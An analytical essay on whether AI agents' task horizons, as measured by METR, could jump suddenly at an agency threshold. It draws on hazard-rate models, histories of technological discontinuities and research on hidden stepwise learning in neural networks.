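| Only between one minute and a working week | 1 | 0% |
| Equally likely at each doubling from two seconds to a working lifetime | 0.59 | 29% |
| Equally likely at each doubling from one minute to a working lifetime | 0.51 | 33% |
| Equally likely at each doubling from one hour to a working lifetime | 0.33 | 40% |
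| Only near expert-level research, beyond a working week | 0 | 50% |

There are good reasons to start the range later than two seconds. The shortest tasks in METR's first suite were quiz questions, where few people would look for long-range planning. More than seven of the 16 doublings came before the first GPT-4 reached five minutes, among models that could barely work as agents. Someone who thinks agency begins to matter only at tasks of an hour or more has about five doublings of evidence, which should hardly change their mind.

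Spreading the probability evenly over doublings is a choice that affects the result. Few people would defend an even spread over hours of human time, because it makes the threshold as likely to fall between 1,000 and 1,001 hours as between one hour and two. On that spread, agents would have covered only forty of 80,000 hours, and the record would be almost no evidence. An even spread over calendar time gives 23%, since GPT-2 came out almost eight years ago and the remaining 11 doublings would take a little over three years at the pace Kinniment and colleagues reported. An even spread over doublings gives 32% if it leaves out the four between two and thirty minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found difficulty nearly flat.

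If Lewis is right in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the even spread can't be derived from anything, and the 29% figure is only as reliable as the judgment that doublings are comparable steps. The other plausible units give similar answers, though.

Under the same assumptions, the chance that the next doubling contains the threshold has risen from 1.9% in 2019 to 2.6% now. In 2019, the 50% was spread evenly over 27 doublings, and now 29% is spread evenly over 11. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the chance of reaching the threshold in the next year is about 9%, compared with about 4.5% if horizons still doubled every seven months. So someone can consistently become both more skeptical that a threshold exists and more worried about the coming year.

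### Hypotheses that move the threshold

The position in the last row of the table looks like an easy way to avoid the argument, because anyone who says the threshold lies beyond whatever agents have reached can ignore the whole record. Whether this is reasonable depends on why they place the threshold there and whether they did so in advance.

In his August 2025 post, Greenblatt gives a reason to expect a change at a particular task length. He thinks people use the same skills for projects of a few months as for projects of a few years, but that the skills for a day's or a week's work are not enough for several months. He expects this general competence to arrive at longer task lengths for AI than for people. His subject was the speed of progress, and general competence is only one version of an agency threshold. But he gave his reason for placing the change at several months when the best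 agents had horizons of about two hours, so growth up to a working week is no evidence against his view. The view can also be tested fairly soon, because three months of work is about 500 hours, which is 3.6 doublings past a working week, or thirteen months of growth at the recent pace.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post placed the change much earlier. The commenter completes long projects as a series of small tasks, each of which takes less than a day, as does deciding what to do next. The commenter therefore expected a team of agents that could do both to reach a "critical mass of competence" and become capable of much longer work. Another reader objected that an agent may be able to do every part of a project without knowing what the parts are. The reply was that breaking a project into parts is also a short task, one that managers do all the time.

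If day-long competence were enough to cross the agency threshold, horizons should have shot up once agents reached it. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about twelve hours in February 2026, and by November the best agents had reached about a working week, which is roughly ordinary growth. The idea could still be right, because METR tests single agents and the commenter had a team in mind. But agents have passed day-long horizons without the predicted jump, so the simple version now looks unlikely.

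Suppose a supporter now says that the critical mass lies at a month instead. If they originally thought an hour, a day, a week and a month equally likely, the first three would now be ruled out. Their belief in a threshold should fall from 50% to 20%, all of it on the month. A supporter who moves to the month and stays at 50% is reasoning as if they had expected the month all along.

Each time supporters move the threshold further out without becoming less confident in it, the hypothesis becomes compatible with a longer stretch of smooth growth. Eventually it is compatible with every possible curve, and then no curve can count for or against it, because evidence supports a hypothesis only when it is more likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals. Supporters then have to rely on other arguments, such as the comparison with human evolution or the claim that agents still lack long-term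 memory.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows where the thresholds lie. Taken literally, that spreads the guess over many possible locations, and each doubling of the task horizon without a jump counts slightly against it. The claim that the threshold certainly lies ahead is much more specific and needs a specific reason.

### What happened when developers scaled up training

The calculation so far gives each doubling the same chance of crossing a threshold. But in 2025 developers scaled up reinforcement learning and the size of their training runs, which was closer to an experiment. If coherent agency appears once a model has had enough practice at acting and seeing results, these were the changes most likely to bring it out. Greenblatt saw no very large jump, but thought the data could fit a single small bump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth closer to the historical average.

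He also recorded how much this changed his forecasts. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and by August he had lowered it to 15%. For the start of 2033 he went from 50% to 45%. The year's evidence multiplied his odds by about 0.53 for the earlier date and 0.82 for the later one. Full automation of research is a different event from an agency threshold, and Greenblatt weighed several considerations. But his updates match the pattern in the table, where a year without a large jump counts heavily against a change in the near future and only lightly against one further off.

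A commenter asked whether he was reading too much into one model. OpenAI may have built GPT-5 to match its competitors with the smallest and cheapest model it could serve, rather than to show how far its methods could go. Companies choose which models to release, and one that found a large jump internally might not release that model. This possibility lowers v in the formula, though probably not by much over a full year, since several companies compete to release stronger models.

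Greenblatt's forecast has held up less well than his observation that the year had no large jump. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years, which would have taken them from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to forty hours around July 2027. GPT-6 Astra had reached forty hours by November 2026, on METR's newer suite. The lack of a large jump was a poor guide to the speed of later growth, even though that growth still came without an obvious leap from one model to the next.

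### How large a breakthrough a jump would need

The size of past breakthroughs also helps in judging whether a jump is likely. The largest in language modeling is usually said to be the transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all of today's language models use. Epoch AI has estimated that it gave the same performance with a tenth to a fiftieth of the computing, which equals about nine to fifteen months of progress at the historical pace.

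If the task horizon doubles every seven months, nine to fifteen months would multiply it by about 2.4 to 4.4. Even this gain did not come in a single step, since two years passed between the transformer paper and GPT-2. It also falls outside METR's record, which starts with GPT-2. Earlier models would probably have failed even the easiest tasks in the first suite.

The size of the jump at an agency threshold depends on what a system past the threshold can do. Suppose it can carry out a year of skilled work, 2,000 hours, as a single project. In mid-2025, when the best horizons were about two hours, a model would have had to jump ten doublings to reach that level. That is nearly six years of progress at the older pace, or five to eight advances the size of the transformer arriving together. From a horizon of one working week, the jump is 5.6 doublings, which is a little over three years of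 progress at that pace, or about three to four such advances.

Nobody has seen a jump of that size in general AI systems, but a narrow system may offer a precedent. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was by a rough estimate an advance worth at least five years of progress at its field's earlier pace. Five years at a seven-month doubling would be 8.6 doublings, more than enough to go from a working week to a working year. However, protein prediction is a single well-defined problem, and years of heavy investment in programming have not produced a comparable single advance.

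The comparison weakens as task horizons grow. Between mid-2025 and November 2026, ordinary growth cut the required jump almost in half, and after three more doublings a working year will be 2.6 doublings away. A single breakthrough not much larger than the transformer would then be enough to close the gap. So even if no plausible breakthrough could have closed it in 2025, that argument will not hold indefinitely.

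### Jumps in the history of technology

Historical data show how often technologies other than AI have leapt ahead of their earlier trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to particle accelerators. For each new record, the researchers extrapolated the earlier trend and counted how many years early the record had arrived. In their example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, so the new record is 95 years early.

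They counted every jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

| Kind of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 (53%) |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 (39%) |
| At least 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 (42%) |
| At least 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 (32%) |

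Ten events produced all 14 jumps in the last row. They include the first Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. AI Impacts warns that its researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the percentages are loose upper bounds for technology in general.

Task horizons should probably be compared with the smoother trends in the survey. Most of the jumps came in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each. In the six trends that measured roughly how well a product did its job, AI Impacts found only two jumps, neither of which amounted to a hundred years of progress. Horizons on software tasks are closer to that group. The survey's two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in image recognition, had no jump of even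 ten years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also reports that trends with a consistent linear or exponential shape were about half as likely to contain a jump as those whose shape kept changing.

The survey also shows that a record without jumps is weak evidence that a trend isn't prone to them. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were robust jumps of a hundred years or more. At that rate, fifteen record-setting AI models in a row would include no such jump about 81% of the time. Even at 4.9%, the average for trends that had at least one such jump, they would include none 47% of the time. So even if the horizon trend were as prone to jumps as the ones AI Impacts selected for being jumpy, its curve might well look as it does.

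Years are an awkward unit for measuring jumps in something that grows as fast as AI. Ten years of progress at seven months per doubling would be 17 doublings, more than it would take to get from GPT-2's task horizon to a working week. A jump from week-long to year-long tasks in one release could still fall far short of the survey's lowest category. The size of a jump in years also depends on which growth curve researchers treat as normal. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if it was growing hyperbolically.

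The atomic bomb is the most worrying case when jumps are measured in doublings. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over roughly a thousand years, that rating rose from about 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons had a rating of around 4,500, another 11 doublings in one step. A plot of explosives up to 1944 would have covered a very long period without a jump of that kind, and it would have been useless for predicting the next point. Grace lists several features that may explain the leap: a newly discovered source of energy, a huge rise in spending, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass of material. Spending on AI has also risen hugely, but whether agency has anything like a critical mass is disputed.

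### New methods and unsampled lengths

The assumption that growth will continue as before has already failed once, at least for speed, when task horizons began doubling faster. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the change to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, and predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizable part of all computing. The pace had not dropped by November 2026. The acceleration Epoch AI found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers.

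Reinforcement learning, as a new training method, changed the slope of the curve without producing the kind of leap that would suggest a new form of agency. Believers in a threshold can reply that a method for learning continuously after release might behave differently. The argument from smooth growth assumes that the next method will affect horizons about as gently as reinforcement learning did, and one example is weak evidence for that.

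The source of the growth is also changing. Between 2019 and 2025, people did most of the research, and the number of researchers and the supply of computing both grew fairly steadily. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic probably comes mostly from AI's help with research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace, because they are only one source of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing for experiments, and if the two matter about equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

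If she is right, people drawing conclusions from the 2019–2025 curve are extrapolating from one research process to another. It isn't clear how this affects the argument. Faster research could bring the next idea as important as the transformer forward by years, but it would also speed up the small improvements that make up ordinary growth. The number of breakthroughs per doubling might stay about the same, in which case the worked calculation would still apply, but over a shorter period.

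The other objection is that METR has never tested agents on tasks of the lengths in question. Even with its third suite, it has measured no horizons much beyond a working week. Most of the 11 remaining doublings cover projects that take months, years or decades, and nobody has a set of such tasks to test agents on.

The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how a leap can come from an unsampled range even when the technology improves gradually. Grace points out that aircraft improved in speed and range by steps after 1903. For a long time this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic, because a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross at all. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, it took them about sixteen hours,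 and they flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress on the earlier trend.

The task horizon could be like the range of planes, which grows steadily every year, while the ability to pursue a goal for months against resistance is like a crossing that is impossible until the range is long enough. In that case, we should expect a smooth horizon curve before the ability suddenly appears.

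Grace's other transatlantic example was easier to forecast. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its path, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, many times the speed of any plane in the 1950s. Anyone who saw rockets gaining speed faster than planes could have predicted a leap in the speed record for delivering weapons, and roughly when it would come, because people knew how wide the Atlantic was. For agency, nobody has established how long a task horizon an agent would need.

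## How many sudden changes can add up to a smooth curve

Whether task horizons will keep growing steadily depends on why they have done so until now. Some researchers attribute the growth to a falling chance of failure at each step of a task, others to models learning many small skills or to increasing computing power. These explanations can all be true at once. If the small-skills explanation is right, AI models may have been changing suddenly all along, even though the curve looks smooth.

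### A constant chance of failure

The simplest account comes from the Oxford researcher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrows the idea of a hazard rate from the statistics of survival. For an AI agent, it is the chance of failing in the next minute of human time, given that the agent has not failed yet. If this rate, λ, is the same in every minute, the chance of completing a task of length t is

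S(t) = e^(−λt)

and the 50% horizon is ln 2 / λ. An agent with a hazard rate of 0.1% per minute has a horizon of 693 minutes, or about 11.6 hours, close to METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Halving the hazard rate to 0.05% doubles the horizon to about 23 hours. A horizon that doubles every seven months therefore means a hazard rate that halves every seven months. Between GPT-2's two seconds and a forty-hour week, the rate would have fallen by a factor of about 72,000.

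Ord uses the model to explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task may fail at a sixteen-hour one, even though the longer task may seem like two eight-hour tasks in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through the first eight hours has only a 25% chance of getting through all sixteen, because it has to succeed in both halves. In general, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

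The model also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's data grow at the same rate. Ududec (2025) raised this puzzle in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, since reliable success might seem much harder to improve. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is always ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon, so both double whenever the hazard halves.

In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, while in the model it is about three times. For GPT-5, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and METR measured 25. Ord had compared the two horizons only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the ratio was four, which he considered within the margin of error. He judged that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable parameter instead of two.

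The constant-hazard model did not fit people well even in 2025. The people METR timed succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model implies a success rate of about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph mixed people of different ability.

### What the hazard might consist of

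A hazard rate describes how often agents fail but doesn't explain why. Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, proposes that the rate is the share of subtasks that an agent cannot yet do. A longer task contains more subtasks, so it is more likely to include one the agent cannot do. If that share is 2% and a task is a random draw of subtasks, the agent has an even chance of completing a task with 34 subtasks. If the share falls to 1%, that number rises to 69.

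Sourbut's best guess is that the share shrinks because of training data. Developers have trained their models on roughly exponentially growing amounts of data, and an agent that has seen many similar subtasks rarely goes far wrong. On this explanation, the horizon would grow more slowly if the supply of relevant examples did. The explanation also doesn't depend on persistence, so the horizon could grow for years without any change in agency.

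A reader of the LessWrong copy of Sourbut's post asked how to tell whether an agent always fails on the same subtasks or could fail on any subtask by bad luck. Repeated runs help, and GPT-5's mostly all-or-nothing results suggest missing knowledge more than bad luck. The reader similarly concluded that some tasks are consistently harder, but that agents occasionally pass some of them.

The LessWrong post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation, in which the hardest subtask decides the outcome. An AI model and a task each draw random numbers, and the number of draws is proportional to the AI model's ability and to the task's length. The AI model succeeds if it holds the highest number, so its chance of success is h/(h + t), where h is its 50% horizon and t is the task's length. This is METR's formula with the slope β fixed at 1. The fitted slopes for 14 AI models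 ran from 0.71 to 1.13, and most were a little under 1, as expected if the human times are noisy. The post's author admits that this explanation ignores failures on easy subtasks, just as Ord's ignores recovery from small errors. Ord replied that he saw the constant hazard as "something of a null hypothesis" and expected something to beat it eventually.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models a task as n independent steps, each of which fails with probability ε. An agent's horizon, the number of steps at which it still succeeds half the time, is about ln 2 / ε, so halving ε doubles the horizon. The error rate usually falls as a power of the computing used in training, and developers have increased that computing exponentially, so the horizon rises exponentially.

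The numbers do not fit this argument neatly. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a language model's error takes roughly 90 times as much training computing, which would mean that ten times the computing lengthens the horizon by only about 40%. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated that ten times the computing multiplied the horizon by about 2.8 in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but hardly at all in training method. The first estimate concerns errors in predicting text and the second concerns errors in carrying out tasks, and better text prediction evidently accounts for only part of the growth in the horizon.

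Whitfill and colleagues also argued that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon. The relation held fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, with some levelling off among the largest models. Applying it to OpenAI's own spending plans moved the predicted arrival of a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. But the calculation assumes that compute for experiments is the only limit on research, so it leaves out the help from AI that probably explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

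The computing account gives a reason to expect smooth growth with or without agency. Spending, chips and data have all grown steadily, and a quantity that depends on them through a power law will grow steadily too. The smooth curve then largely reflects steady investment.

### Whether agents keep the thread of a long task

A constant hazard means that an agent is as likely to fail in its tenth hour as in its first. A falling hazard would suggest that an agent still working after the first hours probably understands what it is doing. A rising hazard would suggest that the agent loses track of the task as small errors and forgotten decisions pile up. How the hazard changes during a task matters more for agency than the length of the horizon does.

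In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest in survival statistics:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the overall scale, and k describes how the hazard changes over the course of a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The value of k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. It had hardly changed for AI models over the years, and progress had come almost entirely from s. Newer models failed less often at every stage of a task, while the pattern of failure over the task stayed the same.

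This may be weaker evidence than it looks for gradual progress and for a lasting difference between agents and people, because a mixture of tasks can imitate a falling hazard, as Ord's first paper warned in a footnote. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a constant hazard of 1% per minute and the other half 0.1%. At the start, the average hazard is 0.55%. After five hours, the agent has failed on almost all the high-hazard tasks, so most of the remaining tasks are low-hazard ones and the average has fallen to 0.16%, even though the hazard on each task is unchanged.

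Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any curve of METR's kind with a slope β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks on which the hazard rises arbitrarily steeply. However accurately METR measured such a curve, it could not rule out agents whose hazard rises as they work through a task.

Repeated runs of the same task can narrow this down. If the hazard within each task is constant, two successes in a row on a task of length t are as likely as one success on a task of length 2t, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, one long run is harder than two short ones because the risk of failure is higher in its second half, so two successes are equivalent to one success on a task less than twice as long. In Zhao's model the equivalent length is 2^(1/k) × t.

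Zhao applied this to the runs METR has published for its first two suites. For agents with horizons above 100 minutes, succeeding twice on a task was typically as likely as succeeding once on a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which points to a rising hazard. No model in either suite gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. The strongest results came from the first suite, where all five leading models showed a rising hazard even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. (Runs in the same batch can share a technical fault that makes them succeed or fail together.) In the second suite, three of the five models that allowed this comparison did. When Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, not estimated, none of the ten leading models showed a rising hazard.

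Even the strong results have two possible explanations. Errors may compound within a task, or long tasks may be harder for AI than their human time suggests, so that failure rates rise from one task to the next even if the agent never loses track of what it is doing. Zhao points out that distinguishing these explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping it at different stages, and planting errors to see whether the agent recovers. METR's data include no such tests. They are also compatible with a threshold that a horizon graph would not reveal. If a new model suddenly learned to keep track of a project's purpose, its risk of failing in the later hours would drop, and METR would record a longer horizon, just as it would if the model made fewer errors throughout.

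*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, likewise calls independent errors a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed. The evidence it reviews suggests that long runs tend to either go well or derail completely, and researchers cannot yet predict what triggers a derailment.

### Sudden learning under a smooth average

Sudden changes are common during training and easier to study there, because researchers can save a model at every stage and examine it. They usually measure progress by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its data. Over a long training run, a language model's loss falls along a very regular curve.

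The best-known exceptions are small networks that researchers studied before 2025. In an effect called grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and fails on all others, then, long afterwards, suddenly starts to get the others right. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed a network that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. They worked out its method, which represents numbers as rotations, and measured how much of that method was present at each point in training. The method had been forming gradually while the network still failed on new sums, and the jump came when the network lost its memorized answers.

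Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found something similar with parity, where a network must learn whether a few hidden positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones. The loss stays flat for a long time and then collapses. The network's weights move gradually towards the right positions during the flat period, so it isn't finding the answer by chance.

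The jumps in both experiments had warning signs, which supports the gradualists. But the signs didn't appear in the network's performance, and Nanda and colleagues could look for the right one only after they had understood the finished network, which supports the gradualists' opponents. Nobody has a comparable description of agency. The networks were also tiny and learned only one task, so a sudden change on that task changed everything they could do.

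*The quantization model of neural scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that a network learns many separate skills, each all at once, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose the nth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/n². The error remaining after n skills is then roughly proportional to 1/n, so learning the tenth skill removes about a tenth of the remaining error, and learning the thousandth removes about a thousandth. The jumps therefore add up to a smooth curve, which gets smoother as training goes on.

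If an agent's hazard rate fell with the number of skills in the same way as the error, doubling the number of skills would halve the hazard rate and double the horizon. Sixteen doublings would need tens of thousands of skills, nearly all of them too small to notice. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated their idea on an artificial set of parity problems, so it remained a theory about how real language models might learn.

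Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on real text in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained more than a hundred language models, the largest with six billion parameters, and tracked the loss on individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model predicts. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training and settled on a lower plateau. When they repeated the training from a different random start, the loss on the same token dropped at about the same point, so the timing was not due to chance. Most of these drops happened early in training, and progressively fewer happened later.

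The overall curve follows from these pieces. If p(τ) is the share of tokens that the model learns at time τ, and g is the shape of a typical drop, the rate at which the total loss falls at time a is approximately

L′(a) ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

Wang and colleagues measured p and g and recovered the observed curve, whether they varied training length, the amount of data or model size. When they changed the training data to favor text containing tokens that the model was about to learn, the loss fell 11% faster. But learning to predict a word at a particular place in a text is a much smaller step than learning to run a project. Their experiments also covered only this first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that developers now use to build agents.

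In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples whose loss changed at the same time. The groups matched the positions of the digits, which the model had learned one after another, but did not reveal carrying, a skill that applies across positions. To find carrying, they had to split each example's loss further, according to the direction in which the model's weights were moving. A breakthrough may therefore be hidden in the average loss, and even in the loss on single examples if each example depends on several skills. The ordinary loss curve shows only breakthroughs general enough to affect much of the data at once.

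The reverse inference, from a smooth curve to hidden jumps, is weaker, because thousands of small jumps would produce a smooth curve but so could a process with no jumps. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) presents a theory in which components that a network learns in sharp steps add up to a loss that falls as a power law, as in Michaud and colleagues' account. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) instead derives a power law from the way networks turn scores into probabilities, and this power law appears whether or not the data contain a range of common and rare patterns.

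### Jumps that come from the metric

The choice of measure can create a jump as well as hide one. Language models of the early 2020s seemed to gain some abilities abruptly, scoring near zero up to a certain size and well above zero beyond it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that many of these leaps came from scoring rules that gave no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose an answer has thirty tokens and counts only if all are right. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time scores 4%, compared with 21% at 95% and 74% at 99%. As per-token accuracy rises steadily, most of the gain in the score comes in the last few percentage points.

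Task horizons do the opposite. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a single trend can yield both a success rate that levels off at 100% and a horizon that grows without limit. With a constant hazard, an agent whose horizon doubles from one hour to 32 hours has the following chances on an eight-hour task:

| Horizon | Chance of completing an eight-hour task |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% |
| 2 hours | 6% |
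| 4 hours | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 71% |
| 32 hours | 84% |

A company that uses agents only for eight-hour jobs would see them go from nearly useless to fairly dependable in three doublings, or about eleven months at the recent pace. The company might well conclude that something fundamental had changed, but METR's graph would show three ordinary doublings. In this case the graph is a better guide than the company's experience to what happened inside the agent, but a worse guide to the consequences.

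Schaeffer and colleagues' argument removes one kind of evidence for sudden change, the leaps in benchmark scores that people once cited as a warning of worse surprises. It does not apply to the breakthroughs that Nanda, Wang and their colleagues found, because those appear in the model's internal structure or in its loss on a single token, and neither depends on an all-or-nothing score.

### How large a shared skill must be to show

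How much unevenness should many small jumps leave behind? Suppose that a horizon grows only through sudden gains, all of the same size, which arrive at random moments. Over a period in which the trend predicts four doublings, the typical deviation from the trend depends on how many gains make up the growth:

| Size of each gain | Gains expected in four doublings | Typical deviation from the trend |
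|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 4 | a factor of 4 |
| 0.1 doubling | 40 | a factor of 1.5 |
| 0.01 doubling | 400 | 15% |
| 0.001 doubling | 4,000 | 4% |

Four hundred sudden gains would leave a wobble in the curve far smaller than METR's margins of error. With forty, the wobble might just be visible. A smooth record therefore rules out growth by a few large, randomly timed leaps, but it is not evidence for or against growth by hundreds of small ones.

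A few large advances can also look smooth if they overlap. Ge and colleagues, whose forecast of a plateau has failed, proved a more general result about technologies that multiply each other's effects. If each technology follows an S-curve and they arrive at regular intervals, the product of their effects first grows exponentially, then more slowly each time one of them levels off, and stops growing after the last. On this model, people who extrapolate METR's line are assuming that new breakthroughs will keep arriving at regular intervals. Reasoning models may have been one such breakthrough.

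So smoothness is compatible with constant sudden change. That is some comfort to people who believe in a threshold, but the same arithmetic counts against them, because a jump that disappears into the average is usually a jump that matters little. Anyone who expects agency to arrive suddenly has in mind one skill, or a few skills working together, that would transform what an agent can do on long tasks. The hazard model makes it possible to calculate how visible such a skill would be. If lacking it causes a share w of an agent's remaining failures, learning it multiplies the horizon by 1/(1 − w):

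| Share of remaining failures due to the missing skill | Horizon grows by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |

The margin of error at the top of METR's second suite is a factor of about 2.3, so a new skill would have stood out only if its absence had caused at least about 57% of the remaining failures. A skill that prevented half of them could have passed for ordinary progress.

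Lacking such a skill should slow the horizon's growth long before the agent learns it. Suppose that the lack causes one failure in every 10,000 minutes of human time, and that only learning the skill can prevent these failures. They make up 1% of the agent's failures when its horizon is about seventy minutes, 10% at 11.6 hours, and half at 58 hours. Without the skill, the horizon could never exceed 115 hours. By 58 hours it would be growing at only half its usual rate, because other improvements could not prevent half of the failures. If the agent learned the skill then, its horizon would jump to 115 hours at once.

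Growth on METR's tasks has shown no such drag. It sped up as time horizons rose toward a working week, so a single missing skill probably did not dominate the agents' failures on those tasks, unless some other improvement was fast enough to mask it. This is better evidence than the absence of a jump, because it also applies to skills that agents still lack. It does not cover skills that METR's tasks never require, or ones that start to matter only in projects lasting months.

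Whether agency could be a skill of this kind depends on the order in which models learn skills. In Michaud and colleagues' picture, models first learn the skills they need most often in training. Nearly every long project requires keeping to a goal, which suggests that agents would have learned most of this skill long ago. But training contains few month-long projects, because they are expensive to set up and slow to score, so an ability that only they exercise could be rare in training even though it is essential to the work. People who expect a threshold at long horizons need a reason like this for why the most widely shared skill would also be among the last that models learn.

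## The argument that horizons must become infinite

One argument implies that the horizon curve must eventually bend upwards, even if no agent ever makes a sudden leap. Suppose developers one day build a system that can do whatever human experts can do, however long the work takes. Its task horizon would be infinite, because it would not begin to fail at any task length. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so somewhere between today's agents and that system, growth would have to become faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

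Kwa and colleagues argue in an appendix to their 2025 paper that a system has an infinite X% horizon if its success rate is at least X% on every task that experts can complete. They call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI). If anyone builds one, the long-term trend must therefore have "an asymptote at the date of AGI deployment", meaning that the horizon grows without limit as that date approaches. They add that an infinite horizon would not make a system all-powerful, because a system that could finish work of any length that people can finish might still fail at things nobody can do.

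If an agent's forty-hour horizon doubled every 3.6 months for thirty years, it would double a hundred times and reach a 32-digit number of hours, which is still finite.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gave a more intuitive version of the argument. If AI systems almost always succeeded at tasks that take a professional ten years, he argued, it would be strange if they could not do 160-year tasks, and stranger if they needed four more doublings at the usual pace to get there. At seven months each, those doublings would take 28 months. Kokotajlo expects that at some point systems that can do very long tasks will be able to do tasks of any length.

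### Why later doublings might come faster

Kokotajlo also proposed a reason for the speed-up. If an agent succeeds at tasks up to a certain length and fails at longer ones, it must lack some skill that the longer ones require. Going from six minutes of work to an hour requires many new skills, while going from one day to ten requires few, although both are tenfold increases. If models learn skills at a constant rate, later doublings of the horizon will take less time.

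Suppose that extending the horizon from one hour to two requires 100 new skills, and that each later doubling requires 10% fewer than the one before, so the next three require 90, 81 and about 73. Infinitely many doublings would then require a total of 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 skills. Models that learn 100 skills every seven months would learn them all in 70 months.

Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland argues that most short tasks depend on specialized knowledge, while very long ones depend more on what he calls long-horizon agency. This means making and revising plans, breaking work into parts, sensing which direction is promising, and noticing mistakes. Knowledge comes in many unrelated pieces, but someone who can plan a one-year project already has most of what a two-year project needs, so he expects progress on long tasks to be more sudden. From his own coding experience, he guesses that this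 effect becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months. The best agents have horizons of about a working week, so they have only just reached that range.

The argument's weak step is its assumption that skills are learned at a constant rate. Long projects are scarce in training data and expensive to practice, so each remaining skill may take longer to learn than the last, which could cancel the advantage of having fewer to learn. Lifland's point about transfer may also apply better to people than to AI models. Employers use week-long work trials to choose people for jobs that last years, and the trials seem to predict success fairly well. But AI agents can pass many such trials and still cannot do most of the jobs. METR's long tasks resemble work trials more than ordinary weeks at work, so agents may complete week-long test tasks long before they can sustain real work over many weeks.

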